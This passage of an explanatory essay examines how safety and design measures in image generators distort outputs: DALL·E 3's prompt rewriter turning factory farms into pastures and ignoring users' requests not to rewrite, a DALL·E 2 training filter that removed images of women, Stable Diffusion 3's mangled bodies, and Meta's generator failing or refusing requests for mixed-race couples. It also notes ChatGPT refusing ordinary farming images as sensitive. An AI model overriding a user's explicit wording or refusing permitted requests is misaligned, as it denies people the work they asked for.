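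With the rewriting on, plain requests produced cows on pasture in all 100 images of a dairy farm and pigs outdoors in 99% of images of a pig farm (95% confidence interval 94–100%). One rewritten prompt described pigs with curly tails "lazily wallowing in the mud". Farmers in rich countries usually cut pigs' tails off soon after birth.

With the rewriting blocked, 60% of the images from plain dairy prompts (50–70%) showed cows only indoors, feeding through metal barriers, and 96% of the pig images (90–99%) showed pigs indoors, behind railings on concrete floors. Images of a "typical" farm changed in much the same way, from almost entirely pastoral with rewriting to indoor housing in 56% of dairy images (46–65%) and 82% of pig images (74–89%) without it.

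When the researchers asked DALL-E 3 to show the reality of most farms and left prompt rewriting on, 94% of the dairy images (88–98%) still showed pasture and 91% of the pig images (84–96%) showed pigs outdoors. In the United States, fewer than 3% of lactating cows have access to pasture. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Image Generator Hides Factory Farm Reality With Romanticised Pasture Scenes* (2026) cites US government data from 2012 showing that more than 99% of nursery and growing pigs were kept in buildings with no outdoor access.

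The requests that named a country allow a closer comparison with real farms. With rewriting on, between 90% and 100% of the dairy images for every country showed pasture. The table gives the results with rewriting blocked.

| Farms | What the figures count | Plain request | "Typical" request | Actual farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy, United States | Pasture | 4% (1–10%) | 10% (5–17%) | Under 3% |
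| Dairy, Germany | Pasture | 6% (2–12%) | 15% (9–23%) | 50% in 2012, projected to be 5% by 2025 |
| Dairy, New Zealand | Pasture | 29% (21–39%) | 57% (47–67%) | 99% |
| Pigs, United States | Indoors only | 95% (89–98%) | 89% (82–94%) | 98–99% |
| Pigs, Spain | Indoors only | 84% (76–90%) | 75% (66–83%) | 94.9% |
| Pigs, Australia | Indoors only | 76% (67–84%) | 65% (55–74%) | About 90% |

Sheng and colleagues correctly point out that the countries come in the right order, but the gap between the United States and Germany is too small to mean much with 100 images each. New Zealand clearly differs from both, so the image model had learned something about where cows graze, and rewriting the prompts erased the difference.

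Rewriting the prompts made the images of New Zealand more accurate. Nearly all of the country's dairy cows go out to pasture, so the images from rewritten prompts were roughly right, while those from unaltered prompts showed far too many barns. The image model without its rewriter was therefore not a reliable guide to farming. It leaned towards indoor scenes, which happens to be correct for most of the countries in the study.

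Even without prompt rewriting, adding the word "typical" made indoor scenes less common or pasture more common in every comparison in the table and in the requests that named no country. The image model itself seems to have associated typical farms with fields to some extent, so the rewriter was not the only source of the pastoral look, although it contributed much more than the image model did, at least outside New Zealand.

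### What blocking the rewriter rules out

This is the clearest test in any of the cases, because the researchers kept the same image model and the same request and removed only the prompt rewriting. The share of indoor pictures rose from 1% at most to 96%. Neither an inability to draw indoor pig farms nor a training filter that had removed pictures of them can explain this change, because both would still have limited the model after the rewriting was removed.

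Some of the pictures' inaccuracies may still have come from limits on what DALL·E 3 could draw. Even the indoor animals were always clean and healthy, and the pigs kept their curly tails. The researchers studied only housing, so they did not find out whether DALL·E 3 could draw a pig with a docked tail when asked.

A more awkward weakness of the test is that the blocking sentence is only a request, which GPT-4 can ignore and did ignore for the "reality" prompts. It still rewrote them, though more simply, and the outdoor share fell to 77% for dairy (68–84%) and 81% for pigs (73–88%). The study's best-known figures, 94% and 91%, therefore come from the one wording for which the researchers never managed to stop the rewriting. We would expect a partial drop if the rewriting was responsible, but the drop does not show what DALL·E 3 would have drawn from the user's own sentence.

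The wording may be the reason, since "A pig farm." already describes a picture, while "Please create an image that..." reads like an instruction to an assistant, which GPT-4 would naturally turn into a description. But the blocking sentence was unreliable elsewhere too. *Human asymmetries in AI art*, a study of where AI images place the person performing an action, used a version of it with requests for simple sketches and found that the system still frequently changed the prompts.

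The sorting rules favoured classifying images as outdoor. A dairy image with one cow on grass counted as pasture, even if the rest of the herd was in a barn, and a pig standing on straw or dirt could count as outdoors. The same rules applied with prompt rewriting on and off, so they can't explain the difference between the two.

Sheng and colleagues also tried comparing products but learned little from it. A pilot with 480 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced mostly close-ups of one to three animals, with too little of the farm in view. They couldn't get the access they needed to test Midjourney, another popular image generator. They named only Western countries, and the same default would be less misleading where intensive farming is rarer.

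### Side effect or concealment

Before this study, the usual explanation was the photographs used to train image generators. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues found that public image collections mostly show farm animals outdoors, and they predicted that image generators would do the same. DALL·E 3 did, but mainly because GPT-4 had been told to elaborate on prompts of a few words. GPT-4 may have learned to add red barns from written descriptions of farms, or it may have added them because OpenAI wanted compelling pictures, which a concrete pen would not provide. The study cannot separate these explanations because the researchers had no way to change GPT-4's instructions, though OpenAI could have done so quickly.

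Either way, the pastures look like a side effect. OpenAI decided that GPT-4 should add detail to prompts, but it has published no instruction to add grass. Sheng and colleagues nevertheless write that the rewriting conveys "disinformation", which they define as the deliberate spreading of false information. Their evidence doesn't show that it was deliberate. Elsewhere they are more careful. They borrow computer scientist Joy Buolamwini's term "coded gaze" for the way people who build a technology can unintentionally build their own outlook into it, and they say they can only speculate about OpenAI's reasons.

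One of their speculations is that OpenAI's testers, who looked out for animal cruelty, flagged routine procedures such as tail docking. Another is that staff thought such scenes too disturbing for the public. This has a little support, since ChatGPT refused some requests for pictures of common farming practices and called them sensitive. But a rule against showing painful procedures would not explain why the pictures showed cows in meadows rather than eating hay in sheds. OpenAI's own documentation also supplied the sentence that brought the sheds back into the pictures, which would be odd to publish if the company wanted to hide them.

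The case that the pictures reflect OpenAI's priorities is better, and it rests on what the company tested. Sheng and colleagues examined 8,000 prompts that OpenAI had used to measure how faithfully DALL·E 3 followed a request. The prompts came from MSCOCO, a public collection of captioned photographs. Cattle appeared in 93 of them, and pigs appeared in one, as food. Of the cattle prompts, 58 described pastoral scenes, 29 described oddities such as cows walking down a street, and six described a few cows in indoor pens.

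This is a gap in the testing, though it may not be the one that mattered. Those prompts measured whether a picture matched its caption. A caption that mentions an indoor pen leaves GPT-4 little to add, so DALL·E 3 could have passed many such tests and still produced a meadow from the prompt "A dairy farm." OpenAI also did not choose the proportions, which came with the collection.

It would have been more useful to check whether the rewritten prompts still meant the same thing as the originals. OpenAI's tests of its rewriter measured whether GPT-4 added race and gender where it should, in what proportions, and whether it handled requests for public figures properly. The company had already been criticized on these subjects or could expect to be. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting might alter a prompt's meaning, but the tests it described for the rewriter did not cover a user who wanted to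 see how most farms really look. It could easily have tried adding a line telling GPT-4 to respect words like "realistic".

There is no sign that OpenAI knew specifically about the farms before the researchers did, and no way to judge how quickly it would have fixed them. The preprint came out in 2025, the same year OpenAI built a new image generator into ChatGPT.

One can defend the meadow as a default. People tend to think of pasture as natural and caring, and someone who types "a dairy farm" may want a pleasant picture for a birthday card. Sheng and colleagues concede that the default suits the public's taste, and they know of no research on whether people would prefer realism. They object that showing farming as people wish it were can persuade them that nothing needs to change. Even without that objection, the defence fails when the user asks for reality, because they have said which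 kind of picture they want.

The side effect could also outlast DALL-E 3, because developers increasingly train new models on material that older models made. Sheng and colleagues give the example of baby peacocks, for which image searches now mostly return charming AI pictures that look nothing like the real chicks. If AI pictures of pastoral farms spread in the same way, a later image model might learn so little about indoor farms that it could no longer draw them well, which would turn the side effect into a capability limit. This is a forecast, and nobody has shown it happening with farms.

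### When the user has a picture in mind

An experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, compared generated pictures with what users were trying to make, rather than with real farms as the farm study had. The Decoder reported that the researchers randomly assigned each of 1,891 participants to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3, or DALL·E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting. Participants didn't know which model they were using. Each was shown a target image and had ten attempts at writing a prompt that would reproduce it as closely as possible.

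DALL·E 3 got closer to the targets than DALL·E 2 did, partly because it was a better model and partly because its users adapted. They wrote longer and more descriptive prompts. Rewriting removed nearly 58% of the advantage. If D₂, D₃ and R are the average closeness to the target with DALL·E 2, with DALL·E 3 and with DALL·E 3 plus rewriting, then

1 − (R − D₂) / (D₃ − D₂) ≈ 0.58

People with the rewriter still did better than people with DALL·E 2, but they kept only about 42% of the gain from the newer model. The Decoder's summary misreports this as a 58% loss of image quality. The researchers also gave DALL·E 3 the unchanged prompts that people had written for DALL·E 2, and even these brought a bigger improvement than the rewritten ones.

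The task put prompt rewriting at a disadvantage, because almost any invented detail is a mistake when the aim is to copy a picture. The experiment also did not measure whether the additions made pictures more attractive to someone with no target in mind, which was the benefit OpenAI had claimed. But the result does show that people who know what they want lose some control over the picture so that people who type three words can get something elaborate. A company could avoid this trade-off by letting users turn the rewriting off. OpenAI instead gave users a sentence to add to their prompts, which only sometimes prevented the rewriting.

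### Rewriting after DALL·E 3

OpenAI's newer image models still rewrote prompts in 2026. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) found that all three systems it tested changed the prompts: DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. With GPT-Image-1.5, developers can choose which language model does the rewriting. The study used a small one, GPT-5.4-nano, so its results may not match what people see in ChatGPT, where the web interface does not show the rewritten text. The study also did not test ChatGPT Images 2.0 or 2.5, though the "thinking mode" of Images 2.0 gives a language model plenty of room to add things.

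Urman and colleagues wrote 280 everyday requests, such as "a living room", and sent each one in English with no country. They then sent translated versions that named a place, for 31 pairings of a language with a country or region. To measure how far naming the place changed the rewritten prompt, they converted each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If e₀ is the vector for the rewritten prompt without a place and e₁ the vector for the one with it, the score is

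M = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

A score of zero means the two vectors point in the same direction. The United States had the lowest average on all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, which suggests that requests naming no country produce somewhat American-looking images. Finland reached 0.47 on DALL·E 3 with requests in Finnish.

A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Finland should differ from one in Texas. The problem is that the rewriters added stereotypes. For Swiss and Nordic places, 77% to 96% of the prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive added words, whatever their subject. Finland got snow and birches even in prompts about politics or advertising. Egypt got pyramids, and Mexico got sombreros and cacti. When the researchers asked GPT-Image-1.5 for a lawyer in Finland, the rewriter put the lawyer in front of snow-dusted buildings with a hint of the Finnish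 flag. The red barns appeared for the same reason. Given a short request, the language model adds the details most obviously associated with "Finland" or "farm".

Sheng's "reality" prompts had failed to get around the rewriter. Urman and colleagues tested whether the added words changed the pictures by using image models that have no rewriter. They collected GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten prompts and gave both these and the originals to two freely available models, Flux 2 and a version of Stable Diffusion. The rewritten prompts produced kangaroos and the outback for Australia, and pubs and cobblestones for Britain, none of which were distinctive of the pictures from the original prompts. India was a partial exception, because the models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, while the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

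This part of the study covered only four English-speaking settings, with a smaller check on Switzerland, and it relied on another AI model to describe the pictures. But the method works for any subject, including farms, as long as the company lets outsiders read the rewritten prompt. Urman and colleagues had planned to include Elon Musk's company xAI, whose image generator also rewrites prompts. Around March 2026, before they could collect the data, xAI's system began returning an empty field in place of the rewritten prompt.

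## DALL-E 2's training filter and the missing women

A researcher can read a rewritten prompt if the company returns it, but a training filter leaves no such record, because it removes pictures before the model is trained. The best-documented case is therefore an old one, in which the developer measured the side effect itself. In a 2022 blog post, OpenAI explained that it had filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for DALL·E 2, the predecessor of the model that drew the farms. A test model trained on the remaining pictures drew fewer women.

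### A filter set to be cautious

OpenAI had collected hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, far too many for people to inspect. It therefore trained classifiers, programs that score how likely each picture is to belong to a category. Staff defined graphic violence and sexual content and gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples of each. They then looked for the pictures that would improve the classifiers most.

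OpenAI improved the filter's classifier in two ways. First, it set the classifier to flag almost anything suspicious and had people label the flagged pictures. Most were harmless, and the classifier learned from them to stop flagging similar ones. Second, to find the violent or sexual pictures the classifier was missing, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different portions of the labelled examples and noted which of these pictures the versions tended to let through. It then searched the whole collection for similar-looking pictures and had people label those too.

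Finally, OpenAI ran the classifiers on the whole dataset and discarded pictures even if they scored fairly low. It reasoned that it could teach a model more later, but that making a model forget something would be much harder. The filter removed about 5% of the data, and most of the discarded pictures didn't break OpenAI's rules.

We should expect this when a filter screens for something rare. Suppose one picture in 100 is explicit, and the filter catches every explicit picture but also flags 4% of the harmless ones. It will discard about 5% of the collection, and four-fifths of what it discards will be harmless.

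To see what the filter did, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit and graphic material, as intended. But when prompted with "a ceo", it produced images of men almost exclusively, while the unfiltered copy produced more men than women. Louis Bouchard (2022), in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2*, reproduces another comparison from the post, in which the filtered copy almost never produced guns when prompted with "military protest".

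### Why the filter removed more women

OpenAI suggested two reasons why the filter removed more images of women than of men. The internet may show women in sexualised settings more often, in which case even a perfect filter would have this effect. The classifiers may also have been biased, and more likely to flag a harmless picture if it showed a woman. Better labelling could fix the bias in the classifiers but not the imbalance in the source images. OpenAI gave the same two reasons again in 2023, but did not work out how much each contributed either time.

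OpenAI did measure the combined effect. The filter used only the images, so the captions provided an independent check on what had been removed. After filtering, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" was 6% less frequent.

That gap is smaller than the pictures of chief executives suggest. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%. A shift of two percentage points seems too small to turn a mixed set of executives into an almost entirely male one. The filter may have removed a larger share of pictures of businesswomen than of women in general, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance in its data. Chance could also have played a part, since OpenAI did not report how many pictures it compared. The caption counts are stronger evidence that the filter treated women and men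 differently.

### Making the remaining pictures count for more

OpenAI's repair left the filter alone and changed how much the model learned from each surviving picture. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and filtered collections, and had it guess which collection each picture *x* came from. The guess gave the picture a weight:

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

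If the filter has made a kind of picture rarer, the classifier will rate such a picture as more likely "unfiltered" than "filtered". At a probability of 80% for "unfiltered", the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Training then multiplies the model's error on that picture by four, which has much the same effect as showing it four times.

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 pictures, half show women and half show men. The filter removes 200 of the pictures of women and 50 of the pictures of men.

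| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) |
| Pictures after filtering | 300 (40%) | 450 (60%) |
| P(unfiltered) | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.556 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6) = 0.455 |
| Weight | 0.556 / 0.444 = 1.25 | 0.455 / 0.545 = 0.83 |
| Pictures × weight | 375 | 375 |

The procedure restores the balance without anyone telling the classifier to look for women, so it can also correct imbalances that nobody has thought of. But it depends on the classifier being fairly weak. OpenAI built the classifier from a simple layer on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. A very powerful classifier might learn exactly what the filter lets through, and every surviving picture would then get the same weight. In the invented collection, that weight would be 0.75, and 450 men would still outnumber the 300 women.

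OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights, and it then behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the examples that had gone wrong. When OpenAI recounted the caption words with the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values, one slightly lower and the other slightly higher. It's unclear which was which, because OpenAI's sentence lists the two words in the opposite order from its earlier figures. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* took "woman" to be the word still down 1%.

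This second count tested the weights rather than the pictures, and OpenAI did not publish how many women appeared in the repaired model's pictures. The repair was meant only to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model already favoured male executives, and OpenAI put that problem outside the scope of the post.

Weights also cannot restore the images the filter removed. If the 200 missing women in the invented collection were mostly swimmers and dancers, the weights make the remaining women, in offices and kitchens, count for more. This corrects the proportion of women in training, but the model still learns little about swimmers. It would also learn little about protesters with guns if the filter removed nearly all images of them.

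### What a threshold costs, and who pays

Let *t* be the score at which a filter discards a picture, M(t) the number of explicit pictures it misses and L(t) the number of harmless ones it loses. The total cost is

C(t) = a · M(t) + b · L(t)

where *a* and *b* stand for how bad each kind of mistake is. Lowering *t* reduces M and raises L. As long as some harmless pictures score higher than some explicit ones, no setting brings both to zero. The data can show how many pictures fall on each side, but they cannot supply *a* and *b*. Someone has to decide how many ordinary photographs of women on a beach are worth losing to keep out one pornographic picture.

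OpenAI's cautious setting implies that it thought *a* was much larger than *b*. Its stated reason, that adding knowledge is easier than removing it, is practical and sensible. But a single *b* treats every lost picture alike, and the filter disproportionately removed pictures of women. A 2022 Vox article stored in the AI Incident Database notes that OpenAI removed sexual content partly because it could disproportionately harm women, and in doing so caused them another harm, "erasure".

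A better classifier reduces both kinds of mistake at once, and OpenAI named improving its classifiers as a next step. For DALL·E 3, in 2023, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation. It wrote that this gave the model more data and reduced its bias against drawing women.

An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures that nobody had asked for, especially of women, even from innocent prompts such as one about a person enjoying a picnic. OpenAI didn't say whether the looser filter had contributed, and it addressed the problem after training instead. When a checker flagged a finished picture as too racy, the system drew it again while steering away from whatever had triggered the checker. On prompts designed to provoke such pictures, the rate fell to 0.7%. As with most rules applied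 after training, a mistake at this stage affects only one picture for one user.

The missing women were clearly a side effect of the filter. OpenAI had no reason to want a model that drew only male executives, and it looked for the problem, published what it found and changed its method twice.

### What newer filters throw out

Twin models like OpenAI's are still uncommon because each comparison means training a model from scratch. For *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained a model several times on collections with between 0% and 9.6% unsafe pictures. They requested 10,000 pictures from each version, mostly with prompts meant to provoke unsafe results. An automatic checker flagged 16.6% of the pictures as unsafe when the training data contained no unsafe pictures, and 26.4% when it contained the largest share. On innocent prompts, the figure was about 1% for every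 version.

Their stricter filter quantifies the threshold problem. It kept a picture only if four different checkers all passed it, and so discarded another 14.7% of a collection that one checker had already cleared. Unsafe results fell from 16.6% to 13.6%, so a developer who chose this filter would give up about one picture in seven for a three-percentage-point improvement.

Some kinds of picture were also much less worth removing than others. The unsafe pictures in the original collection caused a 4.1-point rise in unsafe results. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of those pictures but accounted for only 0.8 points of the rise, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. A filter that removes every gun may therefore deprive a model of a good deal of ordinary knowledge and make it only slightly safer.

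The study also complicates OpenAI's view that one can filter strictly first and teach the model more later. When Friedrich and colleagues gave the cleanest model extra training on attractive pictures that all four checkers rated safe, its unsafe results rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suspect that the extra training made the model better at drawing in general, including at drawing unsafe images.

They did not examine who appeared in the discarded pictures. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied who is removed when filters are applied to text, which is used to train chatbots. They took samples of English web pages, found the sentences that mentioned people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and ran seven published filters over them. A list of banned words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For people with origins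 in formerly colonised countries, it removed 3% of the mentions of women and 1.6% of those of men. Three automatic detectors of toxic language removed under 1% of mentions for every group, but two of them also removed mentions of women at more than twice the rate for men.

Some of this filtering was intended, since pornographic actor was the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women. But modelling, which is not a harmful subject, was also among the occupations they removed most often for women from formerly colonised countries.

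Filters that select for quality rather than safety can disproportionately remove either men or women. In the same study, a filter trained to prefer pages that Reddit users had recommended removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited a filter that used CLIP to choose which captioned pictures to keep, and found that it discarded material associated with women, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions at higher rates. Groups that were already scarce often became scarcer. One cannot predict from a filter's purpose whom it will remove, and outsiders can seldom check. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now tend not to release their filters or describe them in detail.

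Removing data does not always make a model worse. OpenAI also deleted near-duplicates from DALL·E 2's data, because its models had been reproducing pictures that appeared many times. The deletion removed almost a quarter of the data, about five times as much as the safety filter did. OpenAI worried that the model would lose useful variations, such as the same clock showing different times, so it trained another pair of models, one with the near-duplicates and one without. People slightly preferred the pictures from the model trained without them.

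### "Ugly" features and safe training pictures

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied whether image models avoid features people consider unattractive. They had GPT-4 list positive, neutral and negative descriptions of faces and bodies, and turned these into prompts such as "a man with a hooked nose" or "a non-binary person with large ears". They generated 5,984 pictures with two models, and 60 social media users in Britain rated 1,200 of them. None of the prompts was meant to be sexual, but about 22% of the ratings fell in the "not safe for work" half of a six-point scale.

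Dinkar and colleagues report that pictures generated from prompts with negative traits got higher ratings for sexual content whatever the person's gender, but their detailed comparisons are more mixed. Pictures of women with negative traits scored about half a point higher than pictures of women with neutral traits. However, pictures of men with positive traits scored more than half a point higher than pictures of men with neutral traits, and at least as high as pictures of men with negative traits.

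Freepik trained its model F-Lite, one of the two in the study, only on pictures labelled safe for work. F-Lite still produced nudity, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other model, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Training on pictures labelled safe therefore does not guarantee safe output, though some of the labels may have been wrong. The result does not show that filtering caused the link between unflattering traits and nudity. Stability AI had filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for the previous Stable Diffusion, so both models may have learned from filtered data. Isolating the filter's effect would require retraining F-Lite on unfiltered data and giving it the same prompts.

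### Did a filter deform Stable Diffusion 3's bodies?

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024. Users immediately found that it drew people badly, especially people lying on grass, and they filled a forum with images of mangled hands and upside-down women. According to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, many users blamed the company for removing adult pictures from the training data. They thought a model needs to see bare bodies to learn how limbs fit together.

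Justin Maier, who runs Civitai, a site for sharing modified versions of Stable Diffusion, shared this view. He wrote that the filtering was about safety, "but not safety for us—safety for Stability AI", meaning protection from liability. His site allows users to make pornography, so he had a stake in the argument, but he also had long experience with the models.

The theory has some support. Stability AI confirmed in its research paper on the model that it filtered out explicit pictures before training. If it also used a cautious threshold, the filter probably removed many harmless pictures of people lying down or wearing little. In its *License Update*, published in July, the company admitted to problems mainly with body poses and words that were "too rarely seen in the training set". One would expect this if a filter had removed such pictures, but equally if the company had never collected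 many of them.

Evidence from an earlier model somewhat weakens the filter theory. Maier had said in 2023 that filtering had also spoiled the bodies in SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3's predecessor. But Techzine, which called the theory speculation, reported that SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL, did not have these problems. If Stability AI filtered the training data for both SDXL Turbo and Stable Diffusion 3, filtering alone does not explain the deformed bodies, though the newer filter may have been stricter. Users also noticed that Stable Diffusion 3 drew better when they listed adult terms as things they did not want. The words evidently still affected the model, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it had learned them from explicit pictures the filter missed.

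Anyone could download and run Stable Diffusion 3, but outsiders did not have its training pictures or the ones the filter had rejected. They could not train a second version on the unfiltered data, as OpenAI had done with GLIDE. Comparing the model with older ones did not isolate the filter's effect, because Stability AI had also changed the design. Users could train the model further on adult pictures, but any improvement in the bodies it drew would show only that it had needed more examples of bodies, not why it had lacked them.

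The experiments of 2026 don't settle the matter. Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering did not measurably lower three standard scores of picture quality, but those scores measure general realism, how well a picture matches its prompt and how much people would probably like it. None of them measures whether an arm bends the right way. Also, most of the training pictures came from other image models, which could already draw bodies.

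Whatever the cause, Stability AI's testing also had a gap. Its own tests had rated the model better than SDXL in most cases, but the public quickly found the problem with people on grass. The company did not reply when 404 Media asked about the filter. It could have narrowed the question by counting how often words such as "lying" appeared in its captions before and after filtering. In 2022, OpenAI had made its counts across hundreds of millions of captions in a few minutes.

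## Meta's image generator and mixed-race couples

Two months before users found the mangled bodies in Stable Diffusion 3, Mia Sato of The Verge found a fault in Meta's image generator that anyone could reproduce with a few words. When she asked for an Asian man with a white woman, it produced two Asian people. Sato had specified the race of both people, whereas most of the pictures discussed so far went wrong where the user had left something open.

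### A week in April 2024

Sato used the generator in Instagram's direct messages, with prompts such as "Asian man and Caucasian friend" and "Asian man and white wife". The Verge reported on 3 April that dozens of attempts produced one correct picture, from the prompt "Asian woman with Caucasian husband". When Sato repeated that prompt, the generator made the husband Asian. "Asian man and white woman smiling with a dog" produced two Asian people three times in a row, and changing "white" to "Caucasian" made no difference.

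The generator's images also showed patterns in details Sato hadn't specified. Its "Asian women" always looked East Asian, light-skinned and young, though several of the men were older. It added what looked like a bindi and a sari to images of South Asian women, though she hadn't requested them.

When Sato repeated the prompts the next day, she got an error message that began "Looks like something went wrong", as did a colleague. Simpler prompts, including "Asian woman shopping", "Latino man in suit" and "African American man in suit", produced the same error. Forty minutes later "Asian man" worked again, and "Asian man and white woman" again returned two Asian people, according to The Verge's *AI-generated Asians were briefly unavailable on Instagram* (2024). About a week after the first story, Sato found the fault partly repaired.

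Other journalists had the same trouble. A Gizmodo reporter tried every combination of prompts that came to mind and never got a white woman with an Asian man. CNN's Catherine Thorbecke, in *Meta's AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*, described similar failures with Black and white couples. She got a white man with a Black woman and a white man with an Asian woman only after many attempts.

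Meta never explained the fault to Sato or Thorbecke. A spokesperson asked Sato for details such as her deadline and then stopped replying. Meta referred Thorbecke to *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023), a company blog post from the previous September. The post says that Meta is "taking steps to reduce bias", that this is "a new area of research", and that feedback from more users can help. Meta published it before releasing the generator, so it could not have been a response to what Sato found.

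### One race for two people

The prompts that failed are more informative when set beside the few that worked.

| Request | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Asian man, white woman, dog | Two Asian people, three times | The Verge |
| Asian woman, Black friend | Two Asian women | The Verge |
| Asian woman, African American friend | More accurate | The Verge |
| South Asian man, Caucasian wife | Correct once, then two South Asian people | The Verge |
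| Black woman, Asian friend | Two Black women | Thorbecke |
| Black woman, white husband | Black couples | Thorbecke |
| Black Jewish man, Asian wife | Correct, with the man in a yarmulke | Thorbecke |
| Interracial couple | Refused | Thorbecke |

Sato asked for an Asian woman with her Black friend, and the generator drew both women as Asian. When Thorbecke asked for a Black woman with her Asian friend, both came out Black. The generator seems to have applied the race named first to everyone in the picture. It was not simply drawing Asian people whatever the prompt, since the result changed with the order.

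Order does not fully explain the failures, because "White woman and Black husband" worked where "Black man and caucasian girlfriend" failed. Both prompts describe a white woman with a Black man. A rule against such couples should have stopped both, and it would not explain why two friends became women of the same race. Rules also tend to produce refusals, but Meta's generator drew the wrong people, which looks much more like a failure to keep two descriptions separate.

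Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *How Bias Binds*, studied a related failure in an older version of Stable Diffusion. An image generator turns each word of a prompt into a vector that carries the word's associations as well as its definition. In the vectors they examined, "pink" was close to "woman" and "hat" was fairly close to "man". The prompt "an assistant wearing a pink hat" therefore describes the hat and also, without the user intending it, associates the assistant with a gender.

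They tried to remove the unwanted part. If **c** is the vector for "pink" and **s** is a vector for "woman", then

c* = c − (⟨c, s⟩ / ⟨s, s⟩) s

is what remains of "pink" after subtracting everything that points towards "woman". The angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. Their method then puts some of the removed material back during drawing, in whichever direction evens out the result, because plain subtraction can also damage the picture. They report an improvement of more than 10% on prompts of this kind.

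Li and colleagues looked only at gender, so their experiment is an analogy for Meta's case and can't prove what went wrong there. But it shows how a word meant for one part of a picture can affect another. They also found that existing corrections, which worked on "a headshot of an assistant", often failed when the prompt gave the assistant a pink hat. A company that tests its generator only on prompts for one person can miss the problem. OpenAI's published counts from 2025, for example, came from requests for a single person.

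Strictly speaking, Meta's fault was not a capability limit, since the model did occasionally draw the right couple. Meta's own documentation warned users to expect some variation. According to Meta's *Generative AI System Card*, image generation is "not consistent", even with the same prompt. That can excuse a bad picture but hardly a run of them. Suppose "dozens" means only 24 attempts, and that each has an even chance of success. The probability of getting at most one right is

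(1 + 24) / 2²⁴ ≈ 1 in 670,000

The attempts were not a controlled experiment, and Sato kept changing the wording, so they can't give a precise failure rate, but they do show that the generator was very unreliable.

In *A discussion of discussions on AI bias*, the programmer Dan Luu describes a company that did use chance as an excuse. An Asian student at MIT asked Playground AI, an image service, to make her photograph suitable for LinkedIn, and it gave her a white face with blue eyes. Its chief executive asked the Boston Globe whether rolling a one proves that a die is loaded. Luu, whose family is Vietnamese, tried much the same prompt on his own profile picture several times, and Playground AI usually made him white too.

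### The missing forty minutes

The block on "Asian man" needs a different explanation from the incorrect images of couples. The generator could draw Asian men, since it had done so repeatedly for Sato the day before. The block appeared a day after her story and covered prompts naming several ethnic groups, which makes it look like a policy choice. Somebody at Meta probably blocked a list of words while the company decided what to do.

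The timing could still be a coincidence, as Sato acknowledged, and neither of her stories mentions her trying "white man in suit" or just "man in suit" during those forty minutes. If those prompts had also failed, an ordinary breakdown would be the better explanation. Thorbecke's refusal is clearer because the generator returned a message that the image "can't be generated" and that she should try something else, which is the kind of message a system usually gives when a rule blocks a request. Meta may have meant the rule to stop abusive pictures about race, but it blocked the most direct term for what the generator was failing to draw.

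If Meta did block the words, the block was also a poor fix. The fault lay in how the model handled two people at once, and blocking the word "Asian" did not correct it. For a short time, the block prevented all pictures of Asian people, when previously only some had been wrong.

### How a default can beat a request

Rival generators also handled such requests poorly. Luu had noticed that some large companies' models drew East Asian people even when he asked for Southeast Asians. When different companies' products fail in the same way, the cause is more likely to be a weakness in their shared method than a rule at one company. A University of Melbourne study has since measured how such a weakness works in two other generators.

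One can think of a prompt as shifting the odds between pictures. Let *s* be the picture a model usually draws, *a* the contrary picture and *w* the word that asks for *a*. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | w) / P(s | w) = [P(a) / P(s)] × [P(w | a) / P(w | s)]

The first bracket is the default, and the second is how much more often the word accompanies one picture than the other. If the model draws *s* ten times as often as *a* by default, the word has to be ten times as common with *a* to make the odds even. Image generators don't calculate exactly like this, but the formula explains why naming something in a prompt doesn't guarantee that it appears. Nizam and Davis suggested that words for light skin have little effect because people seldom write them in captions. "White" and "Caucasian" may have had little effect in Meta's generator for the same reason, though that can't explain why Thorbecke's prompt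 for Black and Asian friends produced two Black women.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *IMPLICIT-Bench* to test what a system produces by default and what it produces on request for the same scene. They took stereotypes from two collections of sentences written to test language models and had GPT-5.4-mini turn each stereotype into three prompts. One prompt is neutral, such as "A person sprinting on a track field." Another adds the stereotypical attribute, in this case that the person is Black, and the third adds the contrary one, that the person is white.

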